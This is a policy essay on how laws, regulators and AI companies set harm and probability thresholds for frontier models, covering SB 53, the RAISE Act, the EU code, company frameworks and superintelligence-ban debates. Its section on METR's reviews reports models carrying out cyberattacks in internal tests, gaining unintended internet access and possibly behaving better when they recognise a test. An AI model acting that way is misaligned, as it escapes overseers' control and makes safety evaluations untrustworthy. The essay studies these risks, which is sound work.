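Developers have been wrong about such dangers before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards but could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

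*Claude Mythos*, a review of the Mythos Preview system card by thezvi, argues that OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 was nevertheless reasonable, because the company did not know what it had built. Thezvi thinks the two cases differ because the fear about GPT-2 was vague, whereas Mythos Preview could produce attacks on nearly all the world's important software. The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026, but irreversibility was a better argument for caution in 2019. OpenAI was publishing GPT-2 for anyone to download, so it could not have taken the model back, while Anthropic could switch Mythos Preview off.

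Caution can be the right decision even when a tool turns out to be harmless. Suppose fifty tools like the one in the waiting example are delayed, each with a 2% chance of a $20 billion fault. On average, forty-nine of the delays will turn out to have been unnecessary, and each of those will look like a waste of $100 million. Together, though, the fifty delays cost $5 billion and prevent an expected loss of $20 billion. OpenAI's delay also did little harm, since the public waited nine months for the full version of a model with few practical uses.

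GPT-2's harmless release is still some evidence about how well developers judge danger. Someone who had put the chance of serious harm at 50% should trust that judgement less after seeing none, but someone who had put it at 2% has learned almost nothing. If the chance of harm were 2% for each release, fifty releases in a row would still be harmless 36% of the time. The public may stop listening to warnings long before there are that many releases to judge by. A developer can limit that damage by saying in advance how likely it thinks the harm is, which neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in April 2026 did.

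## Laws and company rules that set thresholds by size of harm

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its safety policy did not require it to. Lawmakers and AI companies have also written rules in advance for models that could do great harm. Most of these rules contain a *severity threshold*, an amount of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion, above which special duties apply. Hardly any state how probable the harm has to be. Older rules did address probability. An American judge made it one term in a formula and left courts to estimate it, while some European safety regulators set it as a number.

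### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with a cargo of flour that belonged to the US government. The man who looked after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was negligent if

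B < PL.

Hand's formula restates the break-even rule from the first section. He did not put numbers into it. He reasoned that barges were likely to break loose in a crowded wartime harbour, but that a man who lives on a barge must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he conceded that judges never have the statistics they would need to estimate the probability.

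Because L includes other people's losses, the formula gives a company a reason to protect strangers, but only up to the amount it can pay. Tool B's imaginary owner could pay only $1 billion of a $50 billion loss. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that an injurer's inability to pay for the harm is a reason to set safety rules in advance. His argument justifies a severity threshold without any estimate of probability. It also suggests that the threshold should rise with the developer's wealth, since a lawsuit over a $10 billion loss would still deter a company worth $500 billion.

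### Limits on industrial accidents

Regulators of chemical plants have an advantage over Hand, because engineers keep records of how often pipes, valves and tanks fail. The Dutch government long used a guide value for such sites. The yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people should satisfy

F(N) < 0.001/N²

for N of ten or more.

| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency | Expected deaths per year, if every accident is this size |
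|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

Under the Dutch formula, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This is strongly risk-averse, because a comparison of expected losses would require it to be only ten times rarer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a looser limit in 2001, when it called an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The Dutch limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times stricter. The two limits are probably closer in practice, because Dutch authorities could depart from theirs if they gave reasons, and British operators must reduce even tolerable risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

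Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander pointed out in 1997 that lines of this kind can conflict with expected utility. Suppose factory X can have only one kind of accident, which kills ten people and happens once in 90,000 years, so it breaks the Dutch limit. Factory Y passes because it stays just below the limit at every number of deaths from ten upwards. But factory Y's expected deaths are about 0.00019 a year, compared with 0.00011 for factory X, and some of its accidents are far larger. Anyone who thinks a death in a large accident is at least as bad as a death in a small one should prefer factory X.

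The limits pair a number of deaths with a maximum frequency, so an engineer can work out whether a plant complies. Their flaw is that they apply to each number of deaths separately, and the results are never added up. A regulator could fix this by adding them up, but would then have to state openly how much extra weight a large accident deserves.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the first American law on frontier models in September 2025. Its text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two harms in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also have done one of three things:

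- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing risks of this size, though such a risk doesn't block a release. They must also publish a summary of their assessments with each new model and, normally every three months, report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of using models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the property damage threshold.

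The legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This ties precautions to potential loss, but the law's threshold of more than $1 billion excludes nearly every loss in the earlier sections. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million in one morning. The AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025 also totaled less than $1 billion, and they were spread across thousands of separate complaints. If thieves beat a shared identity check and took $1,000 from each of a million customers, the loss would be exactly $1 billion and would still not exceed the threshold.

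A larger gap is that the definition might exclude even a $50 billion cyberattack if a criminal directs the model step by step, because the criminal is supplying human oversight. This kind of misuse was the main danger Anthropic had in mind when it restricted Mythos Preview.

Smaller harms can still lead to negligence suits, and SB 53 itself treats a loss of control that injures a single person as a critical safety incident. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion mainly determine what developers have to plan for. But with any such threshold, a small difference in the size of a loss can matter more than a large difference in its probability. If one autonomous model has a 10% chance of causing a $900 million loss and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1.1 billion loss, the first has an expected loss of $90 million and the second $1.1 million, yet only the second can meet the $1 billion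 threshold for property damage.

The drafters accepted sharp cutoffs for the sake of clarity. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. The Hand formula fails both tests, since nobody knows how a court will apply it until after an accident. The yearly review does not cover the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which California repeats in its chapter on whistleblowers, according to FindLaw.

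### New York, and disputes over cause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when it passed in June 2025. That bill set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version aligns some key definitions with California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Like California, New York now relies on disclosure. It also now identifies large developers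 by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

New York's earlier bill also required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this requirement with California's wording. The difference could decide many cases. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%. A third of the successful attacks would be due to the model, but any one of them would probably have succeeded without it. A court that asked whether the model more likely than not made the difference would therefore clear the developer in every such case.

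California's "materially contribute" standard looks easier to satisfy, but SB 53 also excludes information that the attacker could have found elsewhere in much the same form. Lawyers could therefore argue over what was on the internet at the time. These disputes matter most after a disaster, when someone has to report it or pay for it. A developer writing a framework beforehand can simply assess how much the model would help an attacker.

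### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the code sets no threshold in deaths or euros. The code names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

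Developers who sign the code agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each risk, though "moderate" counts as an estimate. They also set tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and release a model only if they find the risk acceptable. This trigger is stronger than California's because it can stop a release. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model without either breaking the code.

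### The companies' own frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The low end of that dollar range is over a hundred times California's threshold for property damage. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or a "Critical" one, which could open new routes. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for High capability, and during development as well for Critical capability.

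The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards might contribute to severe harm. The company's researchers run early-warning tests, and a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety review before release.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used much the same figures as OpenAI. Version 3, from early 2026, relies on thresholds for particular dangers and on regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the new version's main principle as flexibility. The company must make a strong argument that its models are safe enough, but it can rewrite the policy at any time.

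| Rule | Harm threshold | How probability enters | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | A public framework, risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follows California | Follows California | Similar disclosures, under a new state office |
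| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm, without a figure | The company's estimate, in words or numbers | Safeguards, and no release if the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability tests | Safeguards before release, and earlier for "Critical" models |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm, in words | Capability tests | A safety review before release |
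| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm, by type of danger | Capability tests and judgements such as "low" | Risk reports and an argument for safety |

All three companies test what a model can do, which engineers can measure, but a break-even calculation would need the probability of harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for evaluating AI systems, calculates expected loss by multiplying three quantities: the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. A capability test provides evidence about what a failure or misuse could lead to. It does not measure how many people will try to misuse the model, so a model that ten vetted laboratories use and one that anyone can download may have the same capability level but very different probabilities of disaster.

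The results can also change quickly. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. The model made little difference. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had seen "concerning results" in such trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. thezvi reprints his statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

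Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, who had criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe. Calvin also complained that the company had created a second, weaker framework to comply with the law. Amodei argued that both changes were needed for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made anyway, including delaying Mythos.

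His examples show that the company sometimes does more than its rules require, but Calvin worries that it might sometimes do less. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that any leading developer will rewrite a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that a company should sometimes accept serious disadvantages to keep a rule it has come to think mistaken, because a threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it doesn't bind anyone. A legislature can also change a threshold set in law, but a developer cannot do so alone in the week of a release.

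As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, which would return some of these questions to the courts.

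### Why probability stays in words

The simplest explanation for the missing probability thresholds is that people can count deaths and dollars after an incident, but they can't count a probability. Whether or not a model causes a disaster in a given year, the outcome does not prove whether the chance was above or below 1 in 5,000. A developer required to keep the yearly risk under 1 in 10,000 would be tempted to report 1 in 20,000, and years without an accident would do little to contradict that claim even if the true figure were 1 in 1,000.

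Defining "material" as a single probability would also be wrong for most cases. Suppose a fully effective safeguard costs $10 million. It is worth buying if the chance of a $1 billion loss is above 1%, or if the chance of a $100 billion loss is above 0.01%. If "material" meant 1%, the law would not cover many risks of a $100 billion loss that are worth preventing. If it meant 0.01%, companies might have to spend $10 million to avert an expected loss of $100,000 (0.01% of $1 billion). A court can count lower probabilities as "material" as the possible loss grows, which is consistent with the Hand formula and with the legislature's phrase about proportion.

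A sliding scale could do the same in numbers, as the Dutch formula did. But chemical regulators could use data from thousands of similar valves to estimate how often one would leak, while a frontier model is often only months old and has few similar predecessors. The vague wording is therefore defensible for now, though it means a company and a regulator can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the law covers the risk.

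### Attempts to supply the numbers

Insurers already estimate losses from some disasters that have never happened. The US Treasury has asked them to imagine a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. *Dark Speculation*, the paper that raised doubts about applying probability theory to events nobody has conceived of, proposes adapting this exercise to AI. One team would write detailed scenarios of catastrophe, separate underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process to gradually identify events that nobody had imagined before.

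The paper starts from a standard insurance model. If N(t) disasters happen in time t and the i-th costs Zᵢ, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

When disasters arrive at a steady rate and their costs are independent of that rate, the expected total cost over a period is the rate times the length of the period times the average cost. Suppose AI has caused two incidents a year, each costing $100 million. An analyst who uses only this record expects losses of $200 million a year and sees no risk of a loss above $1 billion. The writers then describe three larger disasters, and the underwriters price them.

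| Imagined disaster | Yearly rate | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through one shared payment system | 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Attack on a regional power grid | 1 in 500 | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Failure of a national clearing bank | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |

The expected loss rises to $340 million, and the chance of an incident above California's property threshold is now about 1.3% a year, which is high enough that lawyers could argue about whether it is "material".

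*Dark Speculation* stresses that the writers and the underwriters should be independent. This seems right, because vivid details make a story feel likely, even though each one makes it less likely. The paper also predicts that the method will calm some fears, since an underwriter who has to price an implausible story in full may give it less weight than a nervous reader would. Its support for these benefits is a mathematical model. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because the quoted request to insurers covers the losses from the bomb but not its probability, which the AI laws also leave out.

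Surveys ask for that number directly. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts about 24 AI risks in 2025–2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, assuming that organisations and governments kept to their existing practices. A second scenario assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The definitions of the middle and upper levels include these ranges:

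| Level | Deaths or casualties | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion and above |

California's thresholds for deaths and financial loss fall in different rows of this scale. Fifty-one deaths are "substantial" harm, while a loss just over $1 billion is "severe". Tool B's $50 billion loss falls in a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" rows.

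The levels are also too wide for a break-even calculation. An expert who gives severe harm a 5% chance might have in mind 200 deaths, which makes 10 expected deaths, or 500,000, which makes 25,000. Averaging the answers also hides disagreement among experts. If nine experts give a catastrophe no chance and one gives it 10%, the average is 1%, which none of them believes. A survey like this can help a regulator decide which risks to study first, but she could not use it to calculate PL.

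### METR's reviews of Anthropic's "low" risk

If the probability has to stay in words, the next best option is for an outsider to check whether the words are justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave outsiders 186 pages to check. Its longest argument concerns *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims that its developers would reject. According to thezvi, Anthropic breaks this risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic mostly grades these factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" rather than numbers, so they can't be multiplied together.

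Suppose a $500 billion harm is described as "very unlikely" and safeguards would prevent 60% of it. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the remaining expected loss is $2 billion. If it means 1 in 10,000, the remaining expected loss is $20 million. Both readings are ordinary English, and a regulator might accept the smaller expected loss but not the larger.

The overall grade for misalignment had been "very low" in February. Anthropic raised it to "low" in August, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A grade expressed in words should change with the evidence in this way. But the incidents also weakened the argument behind the grade, which relies heavily on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehave. thezvi notes that models had unintended access to the internet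 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company found out only when problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed earlier risk claims by Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the claim but not with Anthropic's case for it, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

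Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable of doing much more harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

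They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is higher than "low". If the methods would grade the risk "low" 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is higher, the report should reduce her estimate only to 14%. If they would grade a higher risk "low" just 5% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 1%. A developer can therefore better support a claim of low risk by showing that its tests catch planted faults than by adding tests of unknown sensitivity.

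Anthropic had stated one of its thresholds more precisely. It would treat automated research as a possible danger once AI had doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic thought its models had not reached this point but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July, nearly four months earlier. The numerical threshold made the disagreement specific enough for an outsider to state, but did not settle it, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

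## The dispute over halting superintelligence

California, New York and the European Union let companies keep building more capable models if they publish plans, report incidents or judge the risk acceptable. Some politicians, scientists and AI company employees want governments to forbid superintelligence before anyone builds it. The term usually means a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters expect it to cure diseases and create great wealth, while opponents fear that people would lose control of it and die out. The potential loss is every human life, and informed people's estimates of its probability range from almost zero to almost 100%.

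### The proposals in late 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said the statement only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable. The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that another coalition repeated the demand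 in March 2026.

Two bills followed in September. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill that the campaigner Miotti calls the world's first to prohibit superintelligence (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in the Congress of the time, according to Cappelletti (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It was still in committee in November (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026), and Sanders plans to revive it in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an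 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

The American bill may cover more than its title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The October statement was aimed at systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill might therefore ban a model that only matched a competent adult, which would be far less capable than the systems the statement's signatories feared. A ban with a wider definition gives up more of the benefits of AI.

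Other proposals stop short of a ban. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders called on 21 September for mandatory testing and asked the United Nations to explore a new oversight body. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability that would rise as safeguards improved. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and gave the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules. Miotti objects that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction.

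### Estimates of catastrophe

The most careful forecasting exercise was a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. The results appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A survey published in 2024 asked more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets several questions about existential risk from AI. Its results appear in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the economist Jones (2025).

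| Group | Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| AI researchers, published 2024 | Existential risk from AI, in several wordings | Not given | 5% or 10% | Not given |

These figures are not directly comparable. "Existential risk" can include a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive, so it should be at least as likely as extinction over the same period. All three rows predate the models of 2026. MIT FutureTech's survey about 2025–2030 covered broad bands of harm rather than extinction, so it does not update them. Some individuals are far more pessimistic than any of the medians. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the Sanders bill, called an existential catastrophe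 the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

### Who has to prove their case

Price, the philosopher who compared AI with the *Challenger* launch, uses the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the rule that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. This is the break-even rule in words, but Price adds a claim about the burden of proof, based on the work of the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent person. Price argues that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so anyone who wants to dismiss the danger must be extremely sure. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an "AI doomsday", arguing that its editors could not have had the expertise to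 be that certain.

This is a convincing argument for investigating the danger, which takes few resources, but the same evidence doesn't necessarily justify a ban. An emergency room tests nearly everyone with chest pain but operates on only some of them. Price himself recommends only that people who study AI's immediate harms and people who study its long-term dangers work together.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want to restrict AI development must justify their probability estimates, because a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider three ways to justify such estimates and find that none of them works.

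- Insurers count past accidents, but nothing that has happened so far closely resembles extinction by AI.
- Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
- A forecaster can ask people to trust her judgement, but a good record on elections does not show that she can forecast extinction.

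Even a long record of forecasts would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would be ahead on the usual logarithmic score. Someone who routinely reports one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks could therefore look excellent for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do exaggerate, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting.

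In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also thinks that people can estimate the risk of extinction by splitting it into parts that have precedents and multiplying the probabilities of those parts. The precedents are that AI already beats people in narrow fields, existing systems do things their designers did not want, and people have driven many less capable species extinct.

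Splitting the question into three parts shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't make the answer precise. If the parts have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 10%, the product is 0.9%. If each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could be anything from 0.03% to 24%. Tokson makes a stronger argument when he says that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

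How much the uncertainty matters depends on how expensive the policy is. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American safety regulators do, and puts annual GDP per person at $85,000. A safety programme that cost 1% of one year's GDP, or $850 per person, and removed a tenth of the extinction risk would break even at a risk of 0.085%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert both estimate a higher risk than that, so they could agree on the programme without settling their dispute. A halt that cost 10% of GDP for ten years, or $85,000 per person, and removed the whole risk would break even at 0.85%, which is above the superforecasters' median and below the experts'. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is serious for a policy this expensive, because the decision depends on whose guess is right.

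### When maximin applies

Tokson proposes to do without the probability. When a new technology has uncertain effects and a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, he says, policymakers can follow maximin and choose the policy with the best worst case. John Rawls, who built his theory of justice on maximin, did not recommend it for every decision. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

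- people cannot estimate the probabilities with any confidence
- they care little about gaining more than the cautious choice guarantees
- the other choices could end in ways they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He added that planners should count only realistic outcomes, which excludes the invented scenarios that can mislead a maximin planner.

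Narayanan and Kapoor's argument strengthens the case for maximin. If they are right that nobody can estimate the risk, Rawls's condition about probabilities is met. Human extinction also plainly meets his condition that the worst outcome be hard to accept. His condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is the hardest to meet, because someone dying of cancer cares a great deal about a cure that superintelligence might find.

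Forgoing superintelligence does not guarantee a tolerable worst case, because a world without it could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If extinction is a realistic outcome of both choices, a maximin planner has no reason to prefer either. She could break the tie by asking which choice is more likely to cause extinction, but she adopted maximin to avoid that question. She could also dismiss one of the extinction scenarios as unrealistic, but this would require a judgement about probability as well.

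She faces the same tie if only one country halts, because in the worst case another country then builds the system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed out that shortly after the October statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to a purely national ban. The British and American bills also call for international agreements, so how well they would protect against extinction depends mostly on whether other countries would join and comply.

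Tokson's position is milder than maximin. The bill he supported, California's SB 1047, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers without stopping development. He also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A strict maximin planner could not accept that, because she judges each option only by its worst outcome.

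### What a 1% risk is worth

Jones, who teaches at Stanford, keeps the probability and uses it to calculate what avoiding the danger is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to roughly 5–10% of income each year. He compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced activity. He does not claim that the response to Covid was the right size.

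This calculation excludes future generations. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which spending may not be able to do. Jones therefore writes the risk that remains after spending x per person as

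δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ the share of it that money can remove, N the number of people and α the effectiveness of their spending. In his main case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average was 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them the best amount was zero.

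These results look too high given the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model seems to compare one year of spending with ten years of protection. If all ten years of spending are counted, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the main case, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above roughly 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the higher of the survey medians, the optimal share of GDP would be about the 15.8% that Jones reports for a risk of 1%.

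The correction makes the answer depend more on the probability than Jones suggests, but it doesn't change the $100,000 figure. Nor is it an argument against cheap precautions, which may work far better than the formula assumes. In the formula, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk.

### Growth against extinction

Safety spending assumes that AI development continues. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when society should stop. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, when consumption is c. Running the AI for another year gains g and costs δv(c), so society should stop when

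v(c) = g/δ.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption was about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. Since this is below the g/δ ratio of 10, society should keep going until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones uses

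u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where a higher γ means more curvature and the constant ū makes life better than death, which scores zero. When γ is 1 the formula becomes ū + ln c. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility, without limit, and v rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or 55. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, utility can never exceed ū, and v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by just 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk.

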